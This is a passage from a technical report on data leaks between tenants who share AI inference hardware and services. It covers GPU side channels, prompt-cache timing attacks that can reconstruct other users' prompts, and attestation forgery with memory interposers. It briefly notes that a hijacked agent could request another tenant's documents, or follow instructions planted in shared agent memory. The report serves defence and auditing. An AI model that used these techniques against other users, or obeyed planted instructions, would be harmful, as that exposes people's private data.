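The last result is weaker than it looks. The count combines the prompt with the reply, and the prompts had only 8 to 18 tokens while the replies had up to 128, so the spy was mostly measuring the reply's length. The test also used one small model that handled a single request at a time, whereas a busy server mixes many customers' requests. The 72% in the second row, still far above the 5% that guessing would give, is probably the best guide to a real attack because a spy could rarely practise on the victim's own machine.

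### Is a coarse leak a security problem?

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings in *PAGE404* but does not consider them a security issue. It argued that the leak is coarse and that tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, the connection that carries the data.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues respond that their attack does not need the spy and the victim to share an NVLink connection, because the leaks come from the counters and the driver. They add that tenants on machines with several GH200s could delay each other through the driver even without a shared link. They respond to the criticism that the attack is coarse by proposing, as future work, a possible extension in which a spy could estimate to within 5% how many times a victim had accessed a region of memory.

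The test results give NVIDIA's position some support. The spy learned which model was running and roughly how much output it produced, but nothing about the content. However, an attacker who controls a program on each side can send content through a covert channel, and even a coarse channel can leak a short key. NVIDIA also advertises MIG as strong hardware isolation, so a customer could reasonably expect partitions not to share a pool of counters.

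The direct remedy would be to give each partition its own counters and its own path through the driver. A vGPU gives each tenant a separate driver, but NVIDIA doesn't offer it on Arm machines such as the GH200. Even where vGPUs are available, the host's manager program still serves all tenants, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues suspect the delays might move there.

*MIGraine* (Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, 2026) suggests that concerns about sharing a GPU are justified. It describes an attack that exploits page faults, which occur when a program needs data that is not yet in GPU memory and has to wait for it to load. Faults in one MIG partition delay those in another, and this leaks information even when the operator provides the partitions as separate vGPUs. Separate drivers therefore don't guarantee protection against this kind of leak.

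| What partitions still share | Where researchers found it | What should close the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Last level of the TLB | Ampere GPUs | A separate part of the TLB for each partition |
| Effects of memory barriers | H100 | Barriers that act only within their own partition |
| Access counters | GH200 | A separate group of counters for each partition |
| The driver's queue for moving data | GH200 | A separate queue, or a separate driver |
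| Handling of page faults | MIG partitions, including those with vGPU | Separate handling for each partition |

Most of these changes need new hardware or a redesigned driver, so an operator can't make them. An operator can still choose which tenants share a GPU.

### A whole GPU still has neighbours

Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes all the on-chip leaks in that table, but data can still leak through the links between GPUs. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) sent data covertly from one GPU to another by causing congestion on NVLink. They reached 70.59 kilobits a second with an error rate of 4.78%, which is about eight times as fast as the channel that uses the GH200's counters.

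The experiments used old hardware: a server with P100 cards and a Google cloud machine with eight V100s. Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that attacks that depend on saturating a link get harder as links get faster. An operator can also avoid the problem by giving all the GPUs on a link to the same tenant, but this wastes capacity if the tenant needs only one or two.

### Data, patterns and control

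The attacks differ in what a tenant stands to lose, and an operator can decide about each loss separately.

With the right card, data is the easiest thing to protect. LeftoverLocals could be fixed in software, and GPUBreach reached other users' memory only on GDDR6 workstation cards with ECC off. None of the attacks on MIG read another tenant's memory. Tenants who don't trust each other should not share any of the four cards that GPUThor affects, even with ECC on, because one tenant can at least crash everyone's work.

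A tenant's ability to take control of the host depends more on whether tenants share a kernel than on how the operator divides the GPU. A tenant in a container may escape through the container toolkit or the GPU driver, even if it has a whole card. If the tenant instead has a whole card in its own virtual machine, and an IOMMU confines the card to that machine's memory, an attack like GPUBreach should give it control of only that virtual machine, which it already controls.

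Patterns are the hardest to hide. They have leaked across vGPUs, MIG partitions and NVLink, and in some cases the manufacturer doesn't regard the leak as a fault. Many tenants can accept this. The hospital, for example, may not mind if a neighbour learns that it runs a common model and writes short replies. A company that wants to conceal which model it has bought has more to lose, as does a tenant that fears a hijacked job might pass keys to an accomplice sharing the hardware.

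| Way of sharing | Tenants for whom it is defensible |
|---|---|
| Taking turns or MPS | One team, or teams that would trust each other with their data |
| Virtual GPUs that take turns | Departments of one organisation, on cards with no known bit flips |
| MIG partitions in containers | Departments of one organisation, with an up-to-date toolkit and driver |
| MIG partitions in virtual machines | Separate customers who can accept that a neighbour may learn what they run |
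| A whole GPU in a virtual machine | Separate customers who can't accept that, if no other tenant uses the same links |

The option in the fourth row is not available on the GH200, which lacks vGPU. Each customer there would need a whole module, which would leave some hardware idle, as dedicated machines always do. The hospital could reasonably run most of its work on a MIG partition in a virtual machine on an ordinary data-centre GPU, and reserve a whole card for any job that holds long-lived keys.

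## Whether tenants can safely share a running model

A model server usually loads one copy of the weights and uses it to answer every tenant's requests, so all the tenants' text passes through the same program and memory. Dividing the GPU doesn't separate tenants who share a model this way, so only the server's software keeps their data apart.

### How one server answers many requests

A language model first processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill, and then produces its reply one token at a time. To keep the GPU busy, the server works in short steps and handles a batch of many tenants' requests in each. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, compared ten common serving programs. All ten work in steps and, by default, admit waiting requests in order of arrival.

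Batching doesn't normally mix tenants' text, because each request is computed only from its own tokens. But the requests compete for processing time, so a tenant can tell from delays how busy the server is. Sun and Xiao cite an attack that reads another prompt in the same batch. It works only on models with a particular design, and the attacker has to know the model's internals and control the victim's batch, which an ordinary tenant can rarely do.

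Saved work is a larger risk. For each token, the model computes numbers called keys and values, which the server stores in the KV cache because the model needs them again for every later token. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the keys and values at roughly 1 megabyte per token, so a 2,000-token prompt takes up about 2 gigabytes. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the server can therefore compute that part once and reuse it, but it can reuse nothing if the first word differs.

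vLLM stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens and finds each block by a lookup key:

lookup key = hash(lookup key of the previous block, tokens in this block)

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out that these cache keys are derived from the text alone, regardless of which tenant sent it. A server can therefore authenticate two tenants correctly and still reuse one tenant's cached computation for the other.

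### What a fast reply reveals

Suppose a server processes 10,000 prompt tokens per second and its reply times vary by about 30 milliseconds. Skipping 2,000 cached tokens saves 200 milliseconds, nearly seven times the usual variation. A tenant who sends a text and gets an unusually fast reply learns that someone recently sent text with the same beginning. Skipping 100 tokens saves only 10 milliseconds, which is hard to detect in one measurement. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the first attempt puts the text in the cache. Some providers make timing unnecessary by reporting the number of cached tokens with each reply.

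How much an attacker can learn depends on what they can guess. If the hospital's prompts begin with a patient's name and date of birth, followed by a long standard form, anyone who has the form can test names. A right guess is easy to detect because it matches the whole text, while a wrong one matches nothing. If the name comes after the form, a right guess matches only a few more tokens than a wrong one and is much harder to detect. In both cases, a match reveals that some tenant asked about that patient, but not which tenant or what the answer was.

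### Audits of commercial services

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) identified this timing leak. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested for it at 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers compared its reply times with those for entirely new prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind and accepted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

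Researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. At OpenAI, a model that converts text to vectors shared its cache among all customers, while the chat model they tested shared its cache only within a customer's organisation. Failing to detect caching was weaker evidence, since DeepSeek reported cached tokens in its replies but the researchers couldn't detect its caching from the timing.

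At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported their findings to them. OpenAI, which had shared its cache globally, closed that leak. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which had also shared its cache globally, kept accounts separate in tests in late 2025, as did OpenAI and Groq. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. It also reports that caches for Claude on Google Cloud are separated by organisation, but Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* states that each cache is limited to one project.

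### Isolation lost through a reseller

These boundaries protect the accounts that the provider can identify. Many customers reach models through a relay, a service such as OpenRouter that forwards requests to several providers. If the relay sends every request with its own credential, the provider treats all the relay's customers as one account.

Fahey sent matching prompts from two OpenRouter accounts and found sharing at all three providers. All of the second account's requests matched the first's at Groq, compared with only 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when each account supplied its own provider credential.

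Sun and colleagues traced the cause with a sequence of four requests. Alice sends a long random text, Bob sends the same text, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends a different one. In a typical leak, the provider reported these numbers of cached tokens:

0, 1,408, 1,408, 0

If the accounts were separate, Bob's first count would be zero. Alice's repeat confirms that the cache was working. Without that check, a zero for Bob could also mean that the cache had failed.

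In this test, five open-source gateways, programs that companies use to run relays, all leaked when their customers shared a credential for OpenAI or Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate credential by default. On OpenRouter, Sun and colleagues found leaks for 12 of 28 popular models. One model showed no leak on the route they tested, and the other 15 were untested or had inconclusive results, so the true number could be higher.

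A relay can't always solve this by giving each customer a separate workspace. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with one organisation and 101 customers has to put at least two customers in the same workspace.

### From one guess to a whole prompt

Finding out whether someone sent a known text is much easier than recovering an unknown one. Wu and colleagues recovered unknown text on their own server, which ran Llama 2 13B on one A100 GPU. The server used SGLang, which at the time served the request with the longest cached match first. Their attack used a second language model to suggest likely next tokens and sent the guesses among dummy requests. The order of the replies showed which guess was right.

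Without prior knowledge, the attack recovered at least part of 95% of prompts, and on average 81% of the text. It fully recovered only 56 of 180 prompts made from fill-in templates. When the attacker knew the template, 60 requests were enough to find one user's gender, age, weight and height, though prompts of this type took 3,115 requests on average. A busy server also pushed text out of the cache before the attack could finish.

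Gu and colleagues couldn't extract prompts from commercial services, because one wrong token ruins every later guess. Sun and colleagues later recovered eight words through a working relay, using 258 requests including the controls. Each word was one of only four known words, so there were 65,536 possible sequences. Recovery is therefore possible on a real service, though patient notes would be much harder to guess.

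### The requests behind a match

Sun and Xiao showed in November 2026 that a provider can't hide a match from the sender by delaying the matching request until it takes as long as any other. The provider still saves GPU time, which speeds up the next requests in the queue.

In one attack, the attacker sends short requests, each asking for a one-token reply, just before and just after the text being tested. If the text is in the cache, the later requests finish sooner. On an idle server, a 1,024-token match made all 16 later requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. On a busier server, the attacker counts the steps in which replies arrive, because other tenants' traffic affects step counts less than times.

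Sun and Xiao measured the attacker's advantage, defined as:

advantage = P(answers "cached" if it is) − P(answers "cached" if it isn't)

An advantage of 1 means perfect detection, and 0 means guessing. With recorded customer traffic at up to half the server's capacity, one attempt had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. For a 1,024-token text at a quarter or half of capacity, the advantage was at most 0.19 when measured from the matching request's own reply time. A defender who checked only that reply could conclude that the leak had almost gone.

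A positive answer can still be wrong if the attacker tests many texts that are unlikely to be in the cache. The attack gave one false alarm in 782 trials. If one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, Sun and Xiao can guarantee only that a positive answer has at least a 14% chance of being right, after allowing for sampling error.

The researchers tested only their own servers, not a commercial service. Reading a 1,024-token text at half capacity took 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds, a burst that some rate limits would block from a single account. Spreading traffic over four servers without regard to their caches cut the advantage of a single attempt to between 0.02 and 0.11, but also made legitimate reuse less frequent.

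### What the defences cost

A separate cache for each tenant removes the matches between tenants. The simplest version reserves memory for every tenant, which wastes space when one is idle. Mixing a secret tenant value into the first lookup key achieves the same separation in a common pool of memory:

first lookup key = hash(tenant value, first 16 tokens)

Each cache key includes the one before it, so putting a tenant-specific value in the first key separates the whole chain. vLLM already supports this and calls it salting. The server or relay has to derive the value from the authenticated tenant, because a tenant who could choose it might choose another tenant's. The value must also stay with the request through every retry and change of format. In one gateway that Sun and colleagues tested, one route to a model kept customers separate and another didn't.

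Estimates vary widely on how much efficiency is lost when tenants use separate caches. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep many of the benefits of caching, since different users rarely send the same long text, but *CachePrune* (2026) reports that separate caches lose most of the efficiency gain. The loss depends on how much text tenants have in common and how often each tenant uses it.

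For example, suppose many tenants use a coding agent with 5,000 tokens of public instructions. Sun and colleagues assume that reading cached text costs 0.1 times the normal price and storing new text costs 1.25 times. With a shared cache that already holds the instructions, a tenant pays the normal price of 500 tokens for each request. With a separate cache, a tenant pays the normal price of 6,250 tokens for the first request and 500 for each later one. A tenant who sends one request before the entry expires therefore pays 12.5 times as much for the instructions with a separate cache as with a shared one, but a tenant who sends 100 pays about 1.1 times as much.

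A compromise is to share the public instructions and add the tenant value before the first private token. Sun and colleagues modelled this by placing 5,713 recorded requests after real agents' instructions.

| Defence | What other tenants can still learn | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches or a tenant value | How busy the server is | 2.29 to 3.14 times the bill with full sharing, in the agent model |
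| Sharing only public text | That someone recently used a public text | 1.7 to 2.5% more than full sharing, in the same model |
| Delaying only the matching request | Whether a text is in the cache, with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 | Tenants lose the faster reply |
| Random delays on every reply | Very little, if the delays are about ten times the time saved | 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply on average |

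Sharing public text looks like the best choice for most services, as long as a person decides which text is public. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) instead describes software that finds shareable text, and reports up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches. If that software marked private text as shareable, it would expose that text.

Even correctly labelled public text can reveal a private question. Sun and Xiao built a system that answered questions from Wikipedia articles, and an attacker tried to tell which of four passages it had fetched for another user. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. An attacker who knew the time of the user's question was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time on a server at half capacity. If the hospital's model looks up a public page about a rare disease, an attacker who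 detects that page may learn as much as from seeing the question. Only fixed text that every request uses, such as an agent's instructions, avoids this problem.

### Filtering before the search

Shared document stores can leak the text itself. A retrieval index holds passages from many documents and represents the meaning of each passage as a vector, a list of numbers. The system converts a question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in the Model Context Protocol, relays OWASP's warning that an index can leak if it mixes documents with different access rules. It recommends a separate partition for each tenant and an access token that the model, retriever and cache all check.

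The tenant filter has to act before the search. Suppose a doctor at the hospital asks for the highest safe dose of a drug in kidney failure, and the system fetches the three closest passages from a shared index:

| Rank | Owner | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insurer | A claim about an overdose in kidney failure |
| 2 | Insurer | Payment rules for dialysis drugs |
| 3 | Another hospital | Dosing notes from a kidney ward |
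| 4 | The doctor's hospital | Its own dosing guideline |

If the system filters the results after the search, it removes all three passages and the model answers without the guideline. Filtering before the search leaves only the hospital's own passages to rank, so the guideline comes first. Filtering afterward often leaves no passages when a tenant owns a small part of the index. If the hospital owns 5% of the passages and ownership is unrelated to rank, the ten closest include none of its own about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

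Filtering passages after retrieval is also unsafe. By then, other tenants' passages have left the store and may have reached a log or a re-ranking program. If the model has summarised them, its answer can paraphrase their content in words a filter may not recognise. Fetching more passages to replace those removed exposes more text.

The filter should take the tenant's name from the authenticated request. If the model supplies the name, a hijacked agent can request the insurer's documents by naming the insurer.

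### Memory, adapters and logs

Agent memory, the notes an agent keeps between tasks, needs the same filter on reads and a separate one on writes. Otherwise an attacker could leave an instruction in shared memory for another tenant's agent to follow. A tenant may also need a separate memory for each user, for example so that a doctor's notes about a patient don't appear in a colleague's unrelated task.

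A fine-tuned adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a shared model behaves. It lets one server offer each tenant a customised model without loading a full copy for each one. The server has to check that the tenant is allowed to use the adapter named in a request, because an adapter may repeat parts of its training data, such as patient notes. The cache's lookup key should also include the adapter, since the same text produces different attention keys and values under different weights.

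Logs can undo this separation if every tenant's prompts end up in one searchable place. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring tools, often run by other companies, that record each model call and retrieval step and, in some configurations, the full input and output. The paper's proposed design reads settings without collecting prompts, and requires that a break-in to one customer's workspace can't expose another's data. Cache entries that a server moves to disk need similar protection because they can be used to reconstruct prompts.

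### What would show that sharing is safe

Authentication alone doesn't make shared state safe, since these leaks occur between tenants who have both logged in correctly. Sun and Xiao prove that there is no way to hide the leak completely and still let tenants benefit from one another's text. In simplified form, if k other accounts have sent a text and an attacker's advantage is at most ε, then:

a tenant's average gain ≤ k × ε × the largest possible gain

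With ten other accounts, an advantage of 0.001 and a maximum gain of one second, a tenant could save at most 10 milliseconds on average. If the advantage is zero, only the provider can benefit. The proof doesn't rule out sharing text that the provider always keeps in the cache, because a match on it reveals nothing about other tenants.

Tenants can therefore share a model's weights and fixed public text, but private text needs a tenant check at every lookup and write. A convincing audit of a service would:

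1. Follow the tenant's identity to the final cache, including through relays, retries and backup routes.
2. Run the four-request test on each route and publish the inconclusive results too.
3. Time the requests queued behind a match as well as the match itself.
4. Plant unique text in one tenant's documents, memory, adapter and logs, and try to retrieve it as another tenant.
5. Repeat the tests after each major software change.

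If a leak appears in none of n independent trials, the highest leak rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Sun and colleagues ran five trials for OpenRouter customers with their own credentials. Five clean trials are consistent with a leak in up to 45% of attempts, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean trials.

Each published audit covers only part of this list. Gu and colleagues tested the most providers, but they did so in 2024 and didn't time the requests behind a match. Sun and colleagues followed identities through relays but didn't test document stores or memory. Expense is unlikely to be the obstacle to a full audit, since Gu and colleagues paid less than $10 for each of their largest tests of a chat model.

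## Whether hardware proof holds against the machine's owner

A tenant that shares neither a GPU nor a running model still depends on the machine's owner. Attestation, a signed report of what software the machine has started, should remove most of that dependence. But the owner controls the room that houses the signing chip, and anyone with a key to that room can pull out the memory modules.

When the hospital rents a machine from a cloud provider, it wants to protect its patient notes from the provider, which owns the hardware. If it instead runs a vendor's model in its own building, the hospital owns the hardware, and the vendor wants to protect the model's weights from the hospital.

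### One company in two roles

The company that runs the hypervisor usually also houses the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) states that AMD designed its confidential VMs to guard against software attacks by that company, but assumed it would not attach equipment to a running machine.

Other descriptions of confidential computing include stronger protection against the machine's owner. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, wants to make it economically unviable for a platform's owner to reach protected data. NVIDIA presents its design for customers' own buildings as an answer to "the theft of proprietary model weights by the infrastructure owner". It lists application bugs and outages among the things the design doesn't protect against, but not physical attacks. However, according to the essay *Private AI clouds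 are the future of inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its confidential computing covers. A vendor relying on this protection therefore needs to know how sophisticated an attack must be to be excluded.

### Three attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts.

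| Attack | Memory type | Equipment | Protection defeated | What researchers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Power to corrupt or replay encrypted memory, and to read and write SGX memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | A key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel's attestation key, and a program's signing keys on AMD |

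SGX, Intel's older technology, protects single programs instead of whole VMs. TEE.fail works on DDR5, the newer memory type, so it reaches recent servers. The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6.

Battering RAM redirects memory addresses so that two of them lead to the same location. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it, had reported a related attack called BadRAM in 2024. Intel and AMD responded with fixes, and AMD's firmware now checks for duplicate addresses when a server boots. That check misses Battering RAM because the interposer, the device that redirects the addresses, turns malicious only after startup, "with just a flip of a switch", as the researchers put it (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

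The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks read encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory without altering it. They show that this traffic can reveal secrets even if nobody breaks the cipher. On AMD's Zen 5 chips, a feature called ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it can't stop a device on the memory connection from reading the traffic.

TEE.fail did not extract AMD's own attestation key. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's design keeps its attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can expose it.

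The TEE.fail attack takes three minutes according to an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and about 15 minutes according to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The attacker also has to control the operating system's kernel, which a machine's owner already does.

### Why repeated ciphertext gives secrets away

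These processors encrypt memory in a way that depends only on the key, the address and the data:

ciphertext = encrypt(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. Suppose the hospital's program stores successive test results, each either "positive" or "negative", at a single address. An eavesdropper who sees ciphertexts A, A, B, A knows that the third patient's result differs from the others. An eavesdropper who also learns any one result from another source knows all four. Intel (2025) describes how the WireTap team used such repeats to build a dictionary that maps ciphertext to plaintext.

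The remedy is freshness, which means adding a counter that changes with every write:

ciphertext = encrypt(key, address, counter, data)

Intel's older SGX design for desktop processors had this protection. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel switched to repeating encryption to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Sakurai adds that Intel discontinued the older design partly because of its performance.

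Checking that data is fresh takes a lot of extra memory and extra reads. If the processor keeps an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, 1 terabyte of memory needs about 128 gigabytes of counters. These don't fit on the chip, so they have to go in the same exposed memory, where an owner could restore an old counter along with old data. The processor therefore has to check the counters against further levels of counters, ending with one that stays on the chip. If each check covers eight counters, 512 megabytes of memory takes 8 levels and 1 terabyte takes 12. Keeping recently used counters on the chip avoids many of the extra reads, but a program that reads scattered parts of a large model's memory would still wait more often.

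An option with less overhead is an integrity check, which detects altered data. Intel (2026) lists a memory encryption mode with integrity. But the check can't detect a passive eavesdropper, who alters nothing, and without a counter, an old block still passes if an attacker restores it along with its old check value.

Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory. Owners of these machines can therefore use an interposer for as long as the machines are in service.

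### What a forged report is worth

With Intel's key, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for software that ran without protection. In the vendor's case, such a report would pass the key server's checks on the processor, and the server would release the model's key to a program that the hospital fully controls.

The researchers also bypassed GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own, and ran the GPU work unprotected. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU produced it. The vendor relies on the CPU's report as evidence that this GPU is attached to the approved VM, so forging the CPU's report removes that evidence.

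The stolen key can come from a machine other than the one the tenant rents. An ordinary verifier accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, so an attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to sign reports for software running elsewhere. A dishonest administrator could do this without ever entering the data centre, by starting the hospital's job outside a protected VM and presenting a report signed with that key. Physical security at the data centre doesn't prevent this unless the verifier also checks which chip signed the report.

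### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and Intel did not change its position after TEE.fail. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, AMD planned no firmware updates in response. Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm that the makers were right to exclude physical attacks. Flashbots, whose BuilderNet service was one of the targets, says that the researchers attacked a laboratory copy and that its threat model already covered such attacks.

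Chuang and colleagues answer that many customers use these processors to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine that presents a valid report, wherever it is. The vendor whose model runs in the hospital is in a similar position. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that RAND's two highest security levels also call for protection against physical attacks. Current Intel and AMD server processors can't provide that without a guarded building.

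Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, makes a more modest claim for the technology. In remarks quoted in the forum post, Glaze calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model, and values the technology for making compelled disclosure of customer data too expensive. The evidence fits this claim better. Installing an interposer in a large provider's data centre would require getting past guards and cameras, probably with help from several people, any of whom might reveal the attack. The hospital's engineers could install one in their own building without anyone stopping them.

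The makers' position fairly describes what they built, but it means that sellers should not offer the feature as protection from the owner. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed another attack that needs physical access, which could let an attacker run code on the security processor that signs AMD's reports. AMD considers this attack outside its threat model but has still released fixes for chips from the 7003 to the 9005 series.

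### The trust that remains

Even a tenant who isn't worried about interposers relies on the chip maker's keys. Sakurai notes that the maker knows either each machine's attestation key or the secret behind it. The forum post argues that a government could defeat the protection by ordering the maker to hand over keys and the cloud provider to hand over traffic. Its author, who works at a company that uses this hardware, acknowledges this is speculative. Apple's requirement of two independent hardware vendors helps if one is compromised, but not if the same government can compel both.

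Firmware updates are a second dependency. AMD derives a different signing key for each firmware version by hashing a secret in the chip repeatedly. In simplified form:

seed for version v = root secret, hashed 255 − v times

Nobody can reverse a hash, so an attacker who steals an old version's seed can't calculate a newer one. But Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret on Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They used only software, with full control of the host and its firmware storage. AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that hold the secret but had not properly blocked writes.

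Someone with the root secret can forge a report for any firmware version, including unreleased ones. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step of the attack as a legacy problem that AMD mitigated in 2021, and AMD told the researchers that its expert saw no need for further action. That mitigation doesn't stop an administrator from reinstalling the old firmware, extracting the secret and forging a report that names the new firmware. The safest response for a tenant is to refuse reports from Milan processors.

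Many customers let the cloud provider's own service check the attestation reports, which means they depend on the provider's signature instead of the chip's. The proof also depends on what the report covers. A host gives each VM tables describing the hardware, and these can contain code that the VM's kernel runs. The BadAML attack used these tables to inject code into confidential VMs. If the measurements leave out the tables, the report looks correct even when the VM is running code that nobody approved.

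Finally, anyone who can edit the verifier's list of approved measurements can admit a malicious program without attacking the chip.

### Public logs of approved software

A public log makes that list harder to misuse. A company can add program hashes to the log but can't remove them unnoticed. The user's device sends data to a server only if the server's measurement appears in the log, so a company that wanted to run a spying version for one customer would have to publish that version's hash publicly.

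Apple's log also holds the servers' encryption keys, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. This prevents Apple from giving one person a unique key and using it to recognise that person's requests. Trail of Bits found that Meta's service had lacked this protection.

Logs leave several gaps. Outsiders still have to examine each logged program, and they may find a backdoor only after it has been used. Whoever runs the log could show different entries to different users, who would notice only if they compared what they see. An owner with a stolen attestation key can forge a report that names an approved program from the log while running something else.

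For physical tampering, Apple takes X-ray and optical scans of its circuit boards during manufacture, compares them with reference images, and repeats the scans on a sample of servers in use. Its relays help here too, because an attacker can't pick out a chosen user's requests. Suppose an attacker controls one server in 10,000 and a user sends 1,000 requests, each to a random server. The chance that at least one reaches the attacker is:

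1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

Random routing does much less for model weights. If every server holds a full copy of the model, an attacker needs only one.

### Proof of location

A tenant can reject keys extracted from unregistered chips by accepting only chips that a known organisation has registered. In Sakurai's design, the organisation reads the unique number of each processor it owns and signs a certificate for it. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then confirms that the chip's number matches the organisation's certificate. A key stolen from an unregistered chip fails because the maker's certificate ties the key to that chip's number. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel processors.

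Several other schemes have the same aim:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys (VLEK) | AMD, on behalf of a registered cloud provider | AMD only, and not intended for other organisations |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | A prototype, tested only in emulation for Arm |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security module | About 300 to 550 milliseconds for the module's report, and another component to attack |
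| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Costly checks, such as witnesses visiting the machine |

The fourth scheme comes from *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which is separate from the alliance of the same name. When the forum post appeared, Microsoft and Amazon signed a statement that a protected workload was running in their clouds, but Google did not for its ordinary confidential VMs.

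Most of these schemes prove who registered a chip but not where it is now. If a provider sells a server and forgets to cancel its certificate, the buyer can still pass the check. The problem is worse on Milan, where an administrator could extract the root secret from a registered chip through software and then forge reports that carry the chip's registered number.

These schemes also work only if the tenant trusts the organisation that signs. They suit a hospital that trusts a cloud provider to lock its doors but not to supervise every administrator. They don't help the vendor, who is worried about the hospital having the machine, because a certificate from the hospital would only confirm that it does.

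### Three adversaries

The evidence is much better for some attackers than for others.

| Adversary | What the evidence supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder without control of the host | None of these attacks works without further access | Bugs in the tenant's own program |
| Dishonest administrator without physical access | Good protection on current, updated chips, if the verifier also checks which chip signed | How often new flaws appear, and how long fixes take |
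| Owner with laboratory tools | Protection fails on Intel and AMD servers for under $1,000 | The cost of attacking the GPU directly, and whether new designs hold |

A remote intruder who gains full control of the host belongs in the second row. Flaws that someone with that control can exploit turn up regularly. One let an administrator load malicious microcode, and AMD issued a fix that a tenant can confirm in the attestation report. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes another, which let an administrator interfere with the integrity of VMs on some Zen 5 products. A tenant that rejects outdated firmware is protected once a fix arrives, but an attacker who finds the flaw earlier can exploit it until then.

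To measure that risk, a provider could plant secrets in protected VMs on fully updated servers, then give an outside team full administrative control of those servers in a locked room. The team would have several months to read a secret or forge a report, and the provider would publish the result either way. The provider should let the team bring a key extracted from a server elsewhere, since a real administrator could do the same.

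For the third row, it would be useful to know how much it costs to copy a model's weights. A chip maker could find out by giving complete servers, including their confidential GPUs, to independent laboratories with budgets of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and asking each to copy the weights. All three published attacks tapped the CPU's removable memory modules. A data-centre GPU's memory is harder to reach because it usually sits inside the same package as the chip, but these experiments don't show how much harder. A vendor that can't wait for such a test should assume that a determined customer can copy any model the vendor installs on the customer's own servers.

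## What it proves to authenticate a model

An attestation report helps the hospital only if the hospital knows what the report should contain. For a model, the hospital needs a hash of the right files, and someone has to vouch for it. The hospital then has three separate questions: whether these are the files the publisher released, whether that model is now answering its requests, and whether the model behaves as its publisher claims.

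### Signing a model's files

Model signing answers the question about files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed for it. Publishers often use the format with Sigstore, an open-source signing service:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and lists the hashes in a manifest.
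2. The publisher logs in, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that names the account.
3. The software signs the manifest, so one signature covers all the files. Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
4. A user who downloads the model hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's name.

Suppose the hospital downloads a model with three files. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

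| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
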